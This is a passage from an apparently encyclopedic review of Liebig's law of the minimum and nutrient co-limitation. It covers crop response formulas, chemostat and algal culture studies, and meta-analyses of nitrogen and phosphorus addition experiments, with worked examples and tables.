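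The two formulas fit the data almost equally well. In grain maize, the plateau formula explained 95% of the variation in yield and the quadratic 94%. But the quadratic put the maximum yield at 332 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with 157 kg for the plateau formula. The formulas differed less on the most profitable dose at the prices that Grimm and colleagues assumed. For wheat, that dose was about 160 kg under the quadratic and 157 kg under the plateau formula, though for grain maize the quadratic dose was still 285 kg.

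In *A Comparison of Alternative Crop Response Models*, Frank, Beattie and Embleton (1990) compared a quadratic, the linear plateau formula, which represents the law of the minimum, and the Mitscherlich–Baule formula, which also has a plateau. They used Heady and Pesek's well-known data on maize yields with nitrogen and phosphorus. Their tests favoured Mitscherlich–Baule. They concluded that maize yields reach a plateau but that nitrogen and phosphorus can replace each other to a limited extent.

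Quirino Paris reanalysed the same maize data in *The von Liebig Hypothesis* (1992) and reached the opposite verdict. He added a square-root polynomial and a new version of Liebig's formula,

*Y* = min(*f*(*N*), *g*(*P*))

in which *f* and *g* are Mitscherlich curves instead of straight lines. Only the scarcer nutrient matters at any point, but each further dose of it adds less than the one before. This version survived. Paris rejected the linear plateau formula and both polynomials at the 1% level, and Mitscherlich–Baule at the 5% level. In a companion article, *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* (1992), he again preferred a Liebig formula for maize with nitrogen and phosphorus, and for cotton with nitrogen and irrigation water.

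All these tests depend on which formulas researchers choose to include. Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs avoided this problem in *A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000) by using no formula. They took twelve data sets on maize and wheat from Hexem and Heady's collection, each with 13 combinations of water and nitrogen. There were usually 44 plots per data set, so most combinations appeared on two or four plots.

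Under the law, adding nitrogen to a crop that is short of water should not change its yield, and neither should adding water to a crop that is short of nitrogen. On a graph with water on one axis and nitrogen on the other, the points with equal yields therefore form right angles. The corners may lie in different places, but with 13 combinations of water and nitrogen, only 82 ways of grouping and ranking the yields fit the law. Berck and colleagues tried all 82 on every data set and compared the loss of fit with the ordinary variation between plots treated alike.

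In four of the twelve data sets, at least one of the 82 patterns fitted, but none fitted in the other eight. This is strong evidence against the law, because the curves could have any shape and one acceptable pattern was enough to avoid rejection. The rejections varied in strength, with test statistics ranging from 21.5 to 85.8 against a cut-off of 21.03.

A second test gave a different result. If nitrogen can partly make up for a lack of water, yields should keep rising along the stretches that the law requires to be flat. In each of the twelve data sets, Berck and colleagues found patterns with no significant average rise or fall along those stretches. This test was easier to pass, because it used only 10 to 20 pairs of yields, and gains on some stretches could cancel losses on others. The two results may also differ because too much water or nitrogen harmed the crop in some plots, which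 would break the law without showing that one input can replace the other.

### Different verdicts from the same data

Frank and colleagues disagreed with Paris mainly because the two studies tested different versions of the law. In its usual form, the law claims both that yield rises in a straight line and that only the scarcest nutrient matters. Frank and colleagues tested these claims together, so they could have rejected the law because either one failed. Paris rejected the straight line but kept the claim about the scarcest nutrient. The essential claim in Liebig's theory is that one nutrient cannot replace another, and Nijland and Schouls agree with Paris that straight lines are not essential to it.

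Even under a strict law of the minimum, there is a biological reason to expect yield to follow a curve as nitrogen is added. According to Nijland and colleagues, nitrogen may make up anything from 1% to 4% of a plant's dry weight. If a well-fed plant takes up more nitrogen for each gram of growth, each extra unit of nitrogen adds less yield than the last, even before any other nutrient runs short.

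Two studies of water and nitrogen reached different conclusions about Liebig's law because they compared it with different things. Grimm and colleagues showed that Liebig's formula usually did better than a polynomial, which could be true even if both were wrong. Berck and colleagues, who used more data sets, compared the law with the plot yields themselves, and it usually failed. The two results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Liebig's formula is often a better approximation than the polynomial, but it is measurably inexact.

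A plateau in yield does not by itself show that one nutrient cannot make up for a shortage of another. Chambers and Lichtenberg found plateaus in a three-year trial in Maryland, where maize followed various winter cover crops and got four doses of nitrogen. But only nitrogen varied, so the trial could not test whether another nutrient could make up for a shortage of it. The Mitscherlich–Baule formula, which allows such substitution, also levels off.

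The plateau in Liebig's formula may vary even if the law of the minimum holds strictly. In *A Cox parametric bootstrap test of the von Liebig hypotheses*, Kaitibie, Nganje and colleagues (2007) studied how livestock gained weight as forage increased. A straight line with a randomly varying plateau fitted better than the standard version of Liebig's formula. In crops, weather and soil could shift the plateau in the same way, so a formula with a fixed *M* would fit badly even if the law held in every field and every season.

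### Crops that respond to several inputs

Trials with several doses give the law of the minimum mixed support. Nijland and Schouls compared yield curves for one nutrient at different levels of another. In many data sets, the curves coincide while the first nutrient is very scarce and then gradually spread apart. With very little nitrogen, for example, extra phosphorus has almost no effect, which is consistent with the law. With somewhat more nitrogen, phosphorus begins to help while nitrogen is still raising the yield, which contradicts the law.

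Nijland and Schouls tested the reciprocal formula by plotting 1/*Y* against 1/*N* for several levels of phosphorus. The formula gives parallel straight lines, while Mitscherlich–Baule gives lines that fan out. The lines were close to parallel for French beans and for one of Mitscherlich's own trials, in which he grew oats in pots with nitrogen and potassium. Oats in another data set showed some fanning. But taking reciprocals magnifies errors in the smallest yields, and Nijland and Schouls had to estimate how much of each nutrient the soil itself supplied, which made straight lines easier to obtain.

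The French beans are the most informative case, because the trial varied nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. With yield in tonnes per hectare and nutrients in kilograms per hectare, the fitted formula is

1/*Y* = 0.0329 + 5.27/*N* + 0.50/*P* + 1.11/*K*

It explains 96% of the variation in 1/*Y*. Nijland and Schouls estimated that the soil supplied 75 kg of nitrogen, 20 kg of phosphorus and 40 kg of potassium. The largest doses in the trial were 360, 290 and 672 kg. Putting these amounts into the formula gives the following yields.

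| Fertilizer | Calculated yield, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Nitrogen only | 10.2 |
| Phosphorus only | 7.5 |
| Potassium only | 7.7 |
| All three | 20.7 |
| All except nitrogen | 9.4 |
| All except phosphorus | 14.0 |
| All except potassium | 13.4 |

If each input were the only one limiting the crop, the nitrogen in the unfertilized soil would allow 75/5.27 = 14 tonnes of beans, the potassium 36 and the phosphorus 40, while the climate and variety would allow 30. The calculated yield is 6.4 tonnes, less than half the lowest of these figures, because several moderate shortages together limit the crop far more than the worst of them would alone. The separate figures are extrapolations, however, and the field has never yielded 40 tonnes. The small gains from adding phosphorus or potassium alone are also partly a result of the formula, which cannot produce a gain of zero.

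The last four rows correspond to a nutrient omission trial, in which agronomists compare a complete fertilizer with mixtures that each lack one nutrient. Leaving out any of the three lowers the yield considerably, a pattern that both co-limitation and a strict minimum can produce. Suppose a soil has enough nitrogen for 3 tonnes of grain and enough phosphorus for 5, and the complete fertilizer raises both to enough for 10. Under a strict minimum, the harvest is 3 tonnes if the fertilizer lacks nitrogen and 5 if it lacks phosphorus, because the omitted nutrient becomes the scarcest. Omission trials are therefore useful for measuring what the soil supplies, but they cannot refute the law. Refuting it requires adding each nutrient alone to the unfertilized soil.

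Water is a less clear-cut case than a mineral nutrient because a crop's needs and its rainfall change from week to week. A crop may run short of water in one month and of nitrogen in another, and the harvest will then respond to both. In Grimm and colleagues' fit for grain maize, each extra millimetre of water up to 381 mm added about 20 kg of grain per hectare, and each kilogram of nitrogen up to 157 kg added about 51 kg. In the plateau formula, adding either input raises yield only where that input is the scarcer one. The eight rejections by Berck and colleagues suggest that maize and wheat often depart from this pattern, but not that water and nitrogen replace each other in any regular way.

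Changing weather cannot explain every smooth curve. Nijland and Schouls also fitted the reciprocal formula to measurements Gaastra published in 1959 of how fast cucumber plants absorbed carbon dioxide at three light intensities. More light and more carbon dioxide both raised the rate over a wide range, whereas Blackman had expected a line with a sharp corner for these two factors. Gaastra's figures are hourly rates, not harvests, so the combined response does not come from adding up days with different shortages.

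### Inferring mechanisms from a curve

A fitted curve can predict yields within the range of a trial, and a careful comparison can rule out some formulas. But the curve is much weaker evidence of what happens inside the plant, because different mechanisms can produce the same shape. In the soil model, roots that respond smoothly still produce Liebig's corner if losses are small enough. Conversely, Berck and Helfand argue in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* that a field can have a smooth overall curve even if every small patch follows Liebig's law, because the limiting nutrient changes at different doses in different patches.

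Data from ordinary farms are even harder to interpret than data from trials. A farm may apply plenty of phosphorus but harvest little because it lacks water, so the average relation between phosphorus and yield can be weak even where phosphorus matters a great deal. For this reason, Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues (2009), in *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*, consider ordinary correlation unsuitable for systems with limiting factors. They recommend quantile regression, which can trace the upper edge of a cloud of points instead of its middle. The upper edge shows roughly how much a crop can yield at each level of phosphorus when little else is short, but not whether a second nutrient would have helped the farms below it.

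## Laboratory cultures of single species

A field crop may respond to two inputs only because different inputs run short in different patches or months. A laboratory culture removes both explanations by keeping one species in well-mixed water under controlled light and temperature, so all the cells experience much the same conditions. If growth still responds to two nutrients, the cause probably lies in the cells themselves.

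### The chemostat and the formulas of Monod and Droop

A chemostat is a culture vessel with a pump that adds fresh medium at a constant rate and an overflow that removes liquid and cells equally fast. If half a litre a day flows through a one-litre vessel, the dilution rate *D* is 0.5 per day, and the cells must double about every 33 hours to replace those that leave. If they grow more slowly, their numbers fall, each remaining cell gets more nutrient, and growth speeds up. If they grow faster, their numbers rise and they deplete the nutrient, which slows growth. The culture settles where the growth rate equals *D*, so the experimenter can choose the growth rate by adjusting the pump.

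Everything that enters a chemostat leaves it in the cells or in the surrounding water, and the experimenter can measure both. When phosphorus is limiting, the overflow contains almost no dissolved phosphorus but plenty of unused nitrogen. Such complete accounting is rarely possible in a field, because rain washes nutrients away. However, Raatz (2018) found that stray bacteria can complicate chemostat results by competing with algae for nutrients.

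The French biologist Jacques Monod proposed the usual formula for growth in the 1940s. If *S* is the concentration of the limiting nutrient in the water, the growth rate is

*μ* = *μ*max *S*/(*K* + *S*)

where *μ*max is the highest possible rate and *K* is the concentration that gives half of it. In a chemostat *μ* equals *D*, so the leftover concentration is *S* = *KD*/(*μ*max − *D*). It does not depend on how rich the feed is. A feed with twice as much of the limiting nutrient produces about twice as many cells, growing at the same rate and leaving the same concentration behind.

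Algae can also grow for a while on nutrients stored in their cells. Michael Droop, who studied marine algae in Scotland, therefore related growth to the cell quota *Q*, the amount of nutrient in a cell:

*μ* = *μ*′(1 − *q*/*Q*)

Here *q* is the minimum quota, at which growth stops, and *μ*′ is the growth rate that a cell with an unlimited store would approach. A cell with twice the minimum quota grows at half of *μ*′.

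Either formula can be extended to two nutrients in several ways. Suppose each nutrient alone would allow half the maximum growth rate. Under the law of the minimum, the cells grow at 50% of the maximum. If the two effects multiply, the cells grow at 25%. A third formula, with the same form as the reciprocal formula for crops, gives 33%. Droop objected to multiplication because cells need so many nutrients. Ten nutrients that each allowed 90% of the maximum would together allow only 35%, although none would be very scarce.

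These formulas describe growth rates. Conservation of matter pushes the final amount of growth in a chemostat towards the law of the minimum, much as it does in the soil model when losses are small. A culture's final amount of growth can differ greatly from what the law predicts only if the composition of its cells can vary.

### A sharp switch in *Scenedesmus*

For *Effects of N:P atomic ratios and nitrate limitation on algal growth, cell composition, and nitrate uptake*, G-Yull Rhee (1978) grew the green alga *Scenedesmus* on media with different ratios of nitrogen to phosphorus. Only nitrogen limited growth below a ratio of about 30 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus, and only phosphorus limited it above that ratio. Water with a ratio of 20 would therefore leave *Scenedesmus* short of nitrogen, although such water counts as deficient in phosphorus by the marine average of 16 to 1.

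As with crops, the formulas differ most near the switch from one limiting nutrient to the other. Under Droop's formula with a strict minimum, cells need twice the minimum quota of both nutrients to grow at half of *μ*′. If the effects multiplied, they would need about 3.4 times the minimum. Rhee's results fitted the strict minimum, not multiplied effects, and so did Droop's 1974 results with phosphorus and vitamin B12.

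Saito and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with biochemistry. A cell short of two nutrients has to build extra machinery to take up both, which should reduce its growth. The reduction may have been too small to measure, especially for vitamin B12, which cells need in minute amounts. They suggested repeating such detailed experiments with two nutrients that both require a lot of machinery.

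### Cultures that use up two nutrients at once

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Thomas Egli and colleagues found a zone of double limitation, in which carbon and nitrogen both limit the growth of bacteria and yeast. Microbiologists had long expected an abrupt switch from one limiting nutrient to the other. In one experiment, the bacterium *Hyphomicrobium* grew on methanol, which supplied carbon, and ammonium, which supplied nitrogen. The dilution rate was 0.054 per hour, so the cells doubled about every 13 hours. Ammonium was left over when the feed had little carbon relative to nitrogen, and methanol was left over when it had a lot. Over a range of ratios in between, the cells used up nearly all of both.

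The zone exists because cells can vary their composition. Suppose cells short of carbon use 8 g of carbon for every gram of nitrogen, while cells short of nitrogen use up to 14 g, storing the extra carbon as fat or starch-like compounds. A feed with less than 8 g of carbon per gram of nitrogen leaves some nitrogen unused, and a feed with more than 14 g leaves some carbon unused. Between 8 and 14, the cells can match their composition to the feed and use up both. If the cells had a fixed composition, the two boundaries would coincide and the switch from carbon limitation to nitrogen limitation would be sharp.

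The zone is wide in slow-growing cultures, whose cells can carry large stores, and narrow in fast-growing ones, whose composition varies less. Its position also shifts with growth rate, because slow-growing cells use a larger share of their carbon to stay alive. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the same medium can therefore produce carbon limitation at a low dilution rate, double limitation at an intermediate one and nitrogen limitation at a high one.

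Yeasts behave similarly. In *Growth and metabolism of Saccharomyces cerevisiae in chemostat cultures*, Larsson, von Stockar and Marison (1993) kept the glucose in the feed constant and varied the ammonium. Over a range of glucose-to-ammonium ratios, baker's yeast consumed both nutrients as fast as the pump supplied them. In *Calorimetric and stoichiometric analysis of growth of Kluyveromices fragilis in continuous culture*, Cooney, Marison and colleagues (1996) found regions of joint carbon and nitrogen limitation in a second yeast over a broad range of dilution rates.

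These results are weaker evidence against the law than the name "double limitation" suggests. Cells may absorb all of a nutrient and store the surplus. In an alga that follows Droop's formula with a strict minimum, phosphorus could limit growth while the cells absorbed all the nitrogen, and adding nitrogen would then produce no more algae. The depletion of both nutrients in the water shows only that neither is in large excess there.

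Carbon is harder to interpret because the carbon that cells store counts toward the yield. In the double-limited zone, extra carbon makes the cells heavier, while extra nitrogen lets them make more protein. The culture may therefore have one limiting nutrient or two, depending on whether the experimenter weighs the cells or measures their protein.

### Nutrients that replace each other or help to acquire each other

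Saito and colleagues sort co-limitation into three types by what the nutrients do inside the cell. The first type covers nutrients with separate functions, such as nitrogen and phosphorus. Rhee and Droop tested this type, and the choice between a strict minimum and multiplication arises only here.

The second type covers nutrients that can replace each other. Many marine algae use the enzyme carbonic anhydrase to convert bicarbonate, the main form of carbon in seawater, into carbon dioxide. In diatoms, a group of algae with glassy shells, the enzyme can work with zinc, cobalt or cadmium. If two metals, with concentrations *S*₁ and *S*₂, replaced each other perfectly, growth would follow

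*μ* = *μ*max (*S*₁/*K*₁ + *S*₂/*K*₂)/(1 + *S*₁/*K*₁ + *S*₂/*K*₂)

Adding more of either metal always increases growth. If both are at their half-saturation concentrations, growth is 67% of its maximum, and doubling either concentration raises it to 75%.

Zinc and cobalt can often replace each other only partially, because each also has functions that the other cannot perform. Zinc cannot replace the cobalt in vitamin B12, for example. Some diatoms grow best with zinc but fairly well with cobalt, while the alga *Emiliania huxleyi* grows better with cobalt. The Antarctic alga *Phaeocystis antarctica* reaches its maximum growth rate only with plenty of both. Saito and colleagues described its growth as the sum of two terms, one for functions that need a particular metal and one for functions that either metal can perform.

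In the third type, cells need one nutrient in order to acquire another. A diatom without enough zinc makes too little carbonic anhydrase and runs short of carbon, even in water full of bicarbonate. The formula Saito and colleagues use keeps Monod's curve for bicarbonate but lets its half-saturation concentration depend on zinc. With *C* for bicarbonate and *Z* for zinc, it becomes

*μ* = *μ*max *C*/(*K*c(1 + *K*z/*Z*) + *C*)

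When bicarbonate and zinc are both at their half-saturation concentrations (*C* = *K*c and *Z* = *K*z), growth is at 33% of its maximum. Doubling the bicarbonate alone raises it to 50%, and doubling the zinc alone raises it to 40%, so the two nutrients are independently co-limiting within a single cell.

Only the third type clearly breaks the law of the minimum, because both nutrients are essential and adding either one raises growth. The second type also departs from the law's arithmetic, but it falls outside the law, which covers only nutrients that have no substitute. Zinc and cobalt act as one input for the functions that either metal can perform. Only experiments can show whether nutrients of the first type follow the law.

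Some pairs of nutrients do not fit a single type of co-limitation. *Iron–Nutrient Interactions within Phytoplankton* (Schoffman et al., 2016) describes cultures of the marine diatom *Thalassiosira* that were short of both iron and manganese. Adding either metal increased growth, and adding both increased it by more than the two separate gains combined. Manganese can replace iron in an enzyme that removes harmful forms of oxygen, but the metals also have separate roles in photosynthesis. Open-ocean diatoms use a copper protein where other algae use an iron one, which saves iron but raises their need for copper about tenfold. Many algae also need copper to take up iron when iron is scarce.

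### An alga short of carbon dioxide and phosphorus

Spijkerman and colleagues used *Chlamydomonas acidophila*, a green alga that lives in very acidic water, to compare formulas for a single species. At a pH of 2.7, carbon dioxide is its only source of inorganic carbon. They kept phosphorus low and gave some cultures air enriched with carbon dioxide and others no added air. They replaced part of each culture once a day, instead of pumping continuously, so that growth rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 per day.

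They fitted four formulas and compared them using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra coefficients. Lower values are better.

| Formula | AICc |
|---|---|
| Effects of carbon dioxide and phosphorus multiply | −250 |
| Phosphorus uptake depends on carbon dioxide | −246 |
| Law of the minimum | −245 |
| Carbon dioxide uptake depends on phosphorus | −198 |

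The multiplicative formula fit best, though its lead of about five points over the law of the minimum is modest. The data clearly rule out the last formula. Spijkerman and colleagues rejected the runner-up partly because it implies that cells short of carbon dioxide should have a lower affinity for phosphorus, which the measurements did not show.

Nutrient concentrations near the cells were too low to measure, so Spijkerman and colleagues calculated the values used in these fits from the uptake measurements, the cells' composition and the growth rate. The formulas therefore predicted growth from numbers that already depended on it. In the enriched cultures, the calculated carbon dioxide concentration was about a hundred times lower than the concentration measured in the water. Spijkerman and colleagues suggest that slime around the cells slowed the gas down, which is plausible but leaves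 the calculated values uncertain.

An earlier addition experiment with the same alga fits the best-performing formula, which multiplies the effects of the two nutrients, poorly. Adding phosphorus raised growth 3.8-fold, and adding phosphorus and carbon dioxide raised it 4.8-fold, but carbon dioxide helped only when the cells also got phosphorus. If the effects multiplied, carbon dioxide alone should have raised growth by the same 26% that it added after phosphorus. The results show serial limitation, with phosphorus limiting growth first and carbon dioxide second. Liebig's law allows this, although Spijkerman and colleagues took the extra gain from the combination as evidence against the law.

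The uptake measurements are more convincing and suggest a mechanism. Cells short of phosphorus could absorb it about 20 times as fast as well-fed cells, but the faster a culture could take up phosphorus, the slower it could take up carbon dioxide. Spijkerman and colleagues think the proteins that carry the two nutrients into the cell compete for space on its surface. An earlier calculation suggests that the carriers for nitrate alone could cover 8.5% of an algal cell's surface. If space is that scarce, a cell that gets more of one nutrient can free some surface for carriers of the other, so both nutrients affect growth. This is an example of the more general idea that organisms divide their resources to relieve several shortages at once.

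### Many combinations of light, nutrients and temperature

Heinrichs, Happe and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Temperature‐dependent responses to light and nutrients in phytoplankton*. They grew four species of algae from a German lake at five temperatures, five light levels and five nutrient levels, or 125 combinations for each species. They used small flasks instead of chemostats and measured the fastest growth in each. They kept nitrogen and phosphorus at a ratio of about 16 to 1 at every nutrient level, so the two resources tested were light and nutrients as a whole.

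In three of the four species, a statistical model in which light and nutrients interacted fitted better than one that added their separate effects. Letting temperature change the interaction improved the fit further. Growth was fastest in warm water with plenty of light and nutrients. The interaction model did not fit better for the fourth species, *Staurastrum*, but contamination had spoiled 25 of its 125 flasks, and a second measure of growth did show an interaction between light and nutrients.

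An interaction of this kind, like a synergistic response, can also arise under a strict minimum. Heinrichs and colleagues compared their model with simple addition, not with the law. The fitted growth rates were often lowest when one resource was abundant and the other scarce, rather than when both were scarce. This result fits neither simple addition nor the law, under which a surplus of one resource does not affect growth.

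Heinrichs and colleagues relate the narrower tolerance of warm, fast-growing cultures to earlier chemostat work by Christopher Klausmeier and colleagues. In that work, the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in slow-growing algae followed the ratio in the supply, but it varied much less in fast-growing algae. Egli's zone of double limitation narrows at high growth rates for a similar reason.

### Measuring how strongly each nutrient limits growth

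In 2008 Saito and colleagues knew of very few experiments that measured growth rates when two nutrients of the first type were scarce, and those favoured a strict minimum. By 2024 Held and Manhart judged that the laboratory data generally refute a strict minimum. They add that such data remain rare, because researchers have to measure growth rates in cultures with very few cells, before the cells change the concentrations around them. The measurements are also too imprecise to show which co-limitation formula is right.

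Part of the difficulty is that a nutrient can limit growth strongly, weakly or hardly at all. Held, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations*, therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a sensitivity. The limitation coefficient of a nutrient is the percentage by which growth rises when its concentration rises by 1%, for small changes:

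*L* = (*S*/*μ*) × d*μ*/d*S*

For a single nutrient under Monod's formula, the coefficient is *L* = *K*/(*K* + *S*). It is close to 1 when the nutrient is very scarce, 0.5 at the half-saturation concentration and close to 0 when the nutrient is plentiful. Under the law of the minimum, only one nutrient at a time can have a coefficient above zero, whereas under the reciprocal formula every nutrient has one. If the first nutrient is at its half-saturation concentration and the second is at twice its own, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2, so growth depends on both nutrients but twice as much on the first.

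Held and colleagues also combine the coefficients into an effective number of limiting factors, which is 1 when a single factor controls growth and 2 when two factors matter equally. Using this method, they found that glucose and ammonium co-limit the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* under common laboratory conditions. The two nutrients limited the growth rate and the final amount of bacteria differently. This makes sense because the final amount depends on what the cells are made of, while the rate depends on how fast they can process each nutrient.

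The graded measure also has a drawback. With precise enough data, almost any nutrient will have a coefficient slightly above zero, so finding co-limitation means little unless the second coefficient is well above zero.

### The global constraint principle

Besides nutrients, cells need enzymes, membrane surface and internal space to grow, all of which are limited. *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law* (Yamagishi and Hatakeyama, 2024; journal version 2025) treats growth as an optimization problem, assuming that cells have evolved the reaction rates that give the fastest growth possible within the limits set by all these resources.

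A small example with made-up numbers shows how this leads to co-limitation. A cell can grow in two ways. The efficient way uses 1 unit of glucose and 2 units of enzyme for each unit of growth. The wasteful way uses 2 units of glucose but only 1 unit of enzyme. If *G* is the supply of glucose and *E* the supply of enzyme, the fastest possible growth is

*μ* = min(*G*, *E*, (*G* + *E*)/3)

With 12 units of enzyme and fewer than 6 of glucose, the cell uses only the more efficient way of growing, and each extra unit of glucose adds one unit of growth. Between 6 and 24 units of glucose, it also uses the less efficient way, and each extra unit adds a third of a unit of growth. Extra enzyme also increases growth in this range. Above 24 units, extra glucose adds nothing. With 12 units each of enzyme and glucose, the cell grows at a rate of 8, and 3 more units of either raise the rate to 9.

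The first two terms in the brackets are Liebig's law, which alone would give 12 instead of 8. The third term is a weighted sum of two resources, and it produces independent co-limitation whenever it is the lowest. Under Yamagishi and Hatakeyama's assumptions, growth with any number of resources is the lowest of a list of weighted sums, and Liebig's law is the special case in which each sum contains only one resource.

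Yamagishi and Hatakeyama prove that, under these assumptions, more of a nutrient never slows growth and each further unit adds no more than the one before. The first part follows because a cell with extra glucose can still do everything it could do before. The second follows because a cell with a glucose supply halfway between two levels can always combine half of the best plan for each, so its growth is at least the average of its growth at those levels. A graph of growth against glucose therefore never bends upwards. They picture this as a barrel whose staves step outwards, so that the water rises more slowly as the barrel fills.

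Yamagishi and Hatakeyama tested the idea on detailed computer models of *E. coli* metabolism. Reducing the supply of oxygen or ammonium lowered growth when glucose was plentiful but not when it was very scarce. Earlier chemostat experiments with little nitrogen broadly agree, though they say the idea still needs thorough testing. The assumption of optimal growth can also fail, for instance when high concentrations of an acid or alcohol poison the cells.

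Diminishing returns to one nutrient would not confirm the principle, because Monod's curve and Liebig's line, which rises straight and then goes flat, never get steeper either. The principle's distinctive prediction is a middle range where cells switch to less efficient reactions and growth responds to two resources. But the second resource may be the cell's stock of enzymes, which an experimenter cannot simply add to the water. A culture could then respond to only one added nutrient, as Liebig's law predicts, even though its enzymes also limited growth.

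## Pooled experiments that add nitrogen and phosphorus

Ecologists estimate how often several nutrients limit growth in nature by pooling the results of hundreds of experiments in a meta-analysis. In most of these experiments, researchers added nitrogen, phosphorus or both. A single field experiment is not enough because it covers one place and often one season. Cultures of a single species are not enough either, because lakes, seas and meadows hold many species at once.

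### Average responses on land, in lakes and at sea

Ecologists long believed that nitrogen is the main limiting nutrient on land and in the sea, and phosphorus in lakes. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) tested this belief with 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 land experiments. It included only studies that had tested both nutrients, because researchers who test just one may choose the one they already suspect is limiting. The experiments lasted about a week on average for plankton and about six years for tundra.

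Some researchers had measured chlorophyll in bottles and others had weighed dried grass. To compare the results, Elser and colleagues used the log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the biomass with fertilizer divided by the biomass without it. A value of 0 means the fertilizer had no effect, 0.69 means biomass doubled, and −0.69 means it halved.

Phosphorus had about the same average effect on land, in fresh water and in the sea. Nitrogen had a similar effect to phosphorus on land and in fresh water, and a stronger one in the sea. Adding both nutrients raised growth more than adding either alone in every environment, most of all in fresh water. The results therefore supported the old belief only for the sea, and even there phosphorus alone increased growth. Elser and colleagues add that most of their marine data came from shallow coastal water, where phosphorus-rich pollution may make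 nitrogen look scarcer than it is elsewhere.

Some habitats differed in the expected way. Forests responded more to phosphorus, which becomes bound in minerals as soils age, and most of the forest trials were tropical. Tundra responded more to nitrogen, perhaps because glaciers had left it with younger soils, but that average comes from only seven experiments.

None of these averages can show whether any one place was short of two nutrients. Suppose one lake is short only of nitrogen and another only of phosphorus, and adding the missing nutrient doubles the plankton in each. Averaged over the two lakes, either nutrient alone increases plankton and adding both increases it more, even though each lake follows the law of the minimum exactly.

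The average response to adding both nutrients was synergistic. Elser and colleagues think the most likely reason is that adding one nutrient quickly makes the other scarce. They infer that in most environments the supplies of nitrogen and phosphorus are closely balanced relative to need. Their explanation describes serial limitation, which is compatible with Liebig's law.

### Sorting 641 experiments

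Harpole and colleagues went back to the same database and classified the experiments one by one. They used the 641 that had all four treatments of a factorial experiment. Let *B*0 be the biomass without fertilizer, *B*N the biomass with nitrogen, *B*P with phosphorus and *B*NP with both. For each experiment they calculated three log response ratios, ln(*B*N/*B*0), ln(*B*P/*B*0) and ln(*B*NP/*B*0), and an interaction index:

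(*B*NP + *B*0 − *B*N − *B*P)/*B*0

The index is the biomass gain from adding both nutrients together minus the sum of the gains from adding each alone, expressed as a fraction of the unfertilized biomass. It is positive when the response is synergistic, zero when it is additive, and negative when it is antagonistic.

Harpole and colleagues then needed a rule for what counts as a response. Only 124 experiments had estimates of the variation between plots or bottles treated alike, which an ordinary significance test requires. They classified those 124 with such a test and found that a fixed threshold of 38.5% best reproduced the result. *Anaemic Streams* (Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues, 2026) gives the two cut-offs that follow from this threshold: a log response ratio above 0.326 (ln 1.385) and an interaction index above 0.385.

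Four invented experiments show how the rule works. The biomass without fertilizer is 100 in each.

| Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both | Log ratios (N, P, both) | Interaction index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 105 | 250 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.92 | 1.35 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| 170 | 105 | 300 | 0.53, 0.05, 1.10 | 1.25 | Serial limitation |
| 160 | 150 | 300 | 0.47, 0.41, 1.10 | 0.90 | Independent co-limitation |
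| 170 | 105 | 180 | 0.53, 0.05, 0.59 | 0.05 | Single limitation |

In the top row, neither nutrient alone reaches the 38.5% threshold, but the two together add 150%. In the second row, nitrogen alone passes the threshold, and phosphorus helps only when added with nitrogen. In the third row, each nutrient passes the threshold alone. The bottom row differs from the second only in the combined treatment, where phosphorus adds almost nothing to the effect of nitrogen.

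The 641 real experiments fell into these categories:

| Category | Experiments | Share of all 641 | Share of the 415 that showed limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% | 27% |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% | 16% |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% | 34% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% | 23% |
| Negative response | 95 | 15% | – |
| No response | 131 | 20% | – |

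The proportions were similar in fresh water, in the sea and on land.

### How many of the results contradict the law

Harpole and colleagues emphasize that 28% of the experiments showed strict co-limitation, either simultaneous or independent. Excluding experiments with a negative response or no response raises the share to 43%. But more experiments showed serial or single limitation (236) than strict co-limitation (179), and both serial and single limitation are consistent with the law of the minimum.

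They conclude that the results reject the law in at least one study out of four. That figure is too high, because it counts simultaneous co-limitation as a violation, although the law allows it when the two supplies are nearly balanced. The supplies need not be very close to balanced, because the threshold for a response is high. If the scarcer nutrient allows 100 units of biomass and the other allows 130, adding the scarcer one raises biomass by 30%, which is too little to count as a response, so serial limitation is classified as simultaneous co-limitation.

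A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose the law holds everywhere, and the second nutrient would allow between one and ten times as much growth as the scarcest one, with the ratio spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In 14% of places, the second nutrient would then allow at most 38.5% more growth than the scarcest. Of the 350 experiments that showed simultaneous, serial or single limitation, 114 (33%) showed the simultaneous pattern. So either the supplies are more closely balanced than in this example, as Elser and colleagues inferred, or some of these communities do not follow the law.

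Only the 65 cases of independent co-limitation, 16% of the experiments that showed limitation, clearly contradict the law. Even these results are for whole communities, in which some species may lack nitrogen and others phosphorus.

Synergy is a much poorer test of the law. Harpole and colleagues found it in 54% of the experiments, but these included all 141 cases of serial limitation and all 114 cases of simultaneous co-limitation, which are synergistic by definition. The law can explain all 255 of those cases. It cannot explain the 65 cases of independent co-limitation, yet 29 of them showed no synergy, with 7 additive and 22 less than additive. The other 36 were synergistic.

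These categories contain 291 synergistic experiments, only 45% of the total. The rest of the 54% that were synergistic probably come mostly from the negative responses. For example, if adding nitrogen alone cuts biomass from 100 to 60, adding phosphorus alone leaves it at 100, and adding both raises it to 120, the interaction index is 0.6, even though adding both increased biomass by only 20%.

*Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)* reports a pot experiment in which extra nitrogen did not increase the barley's growth when phosphorus was at or below 0.25 millimoles. Above that level, nitrogen increased growth strongly, while further phosphorus had little or no effect. The paper calls this a synergistic interaction, but a strict law of the minimum would produce the same pattern.

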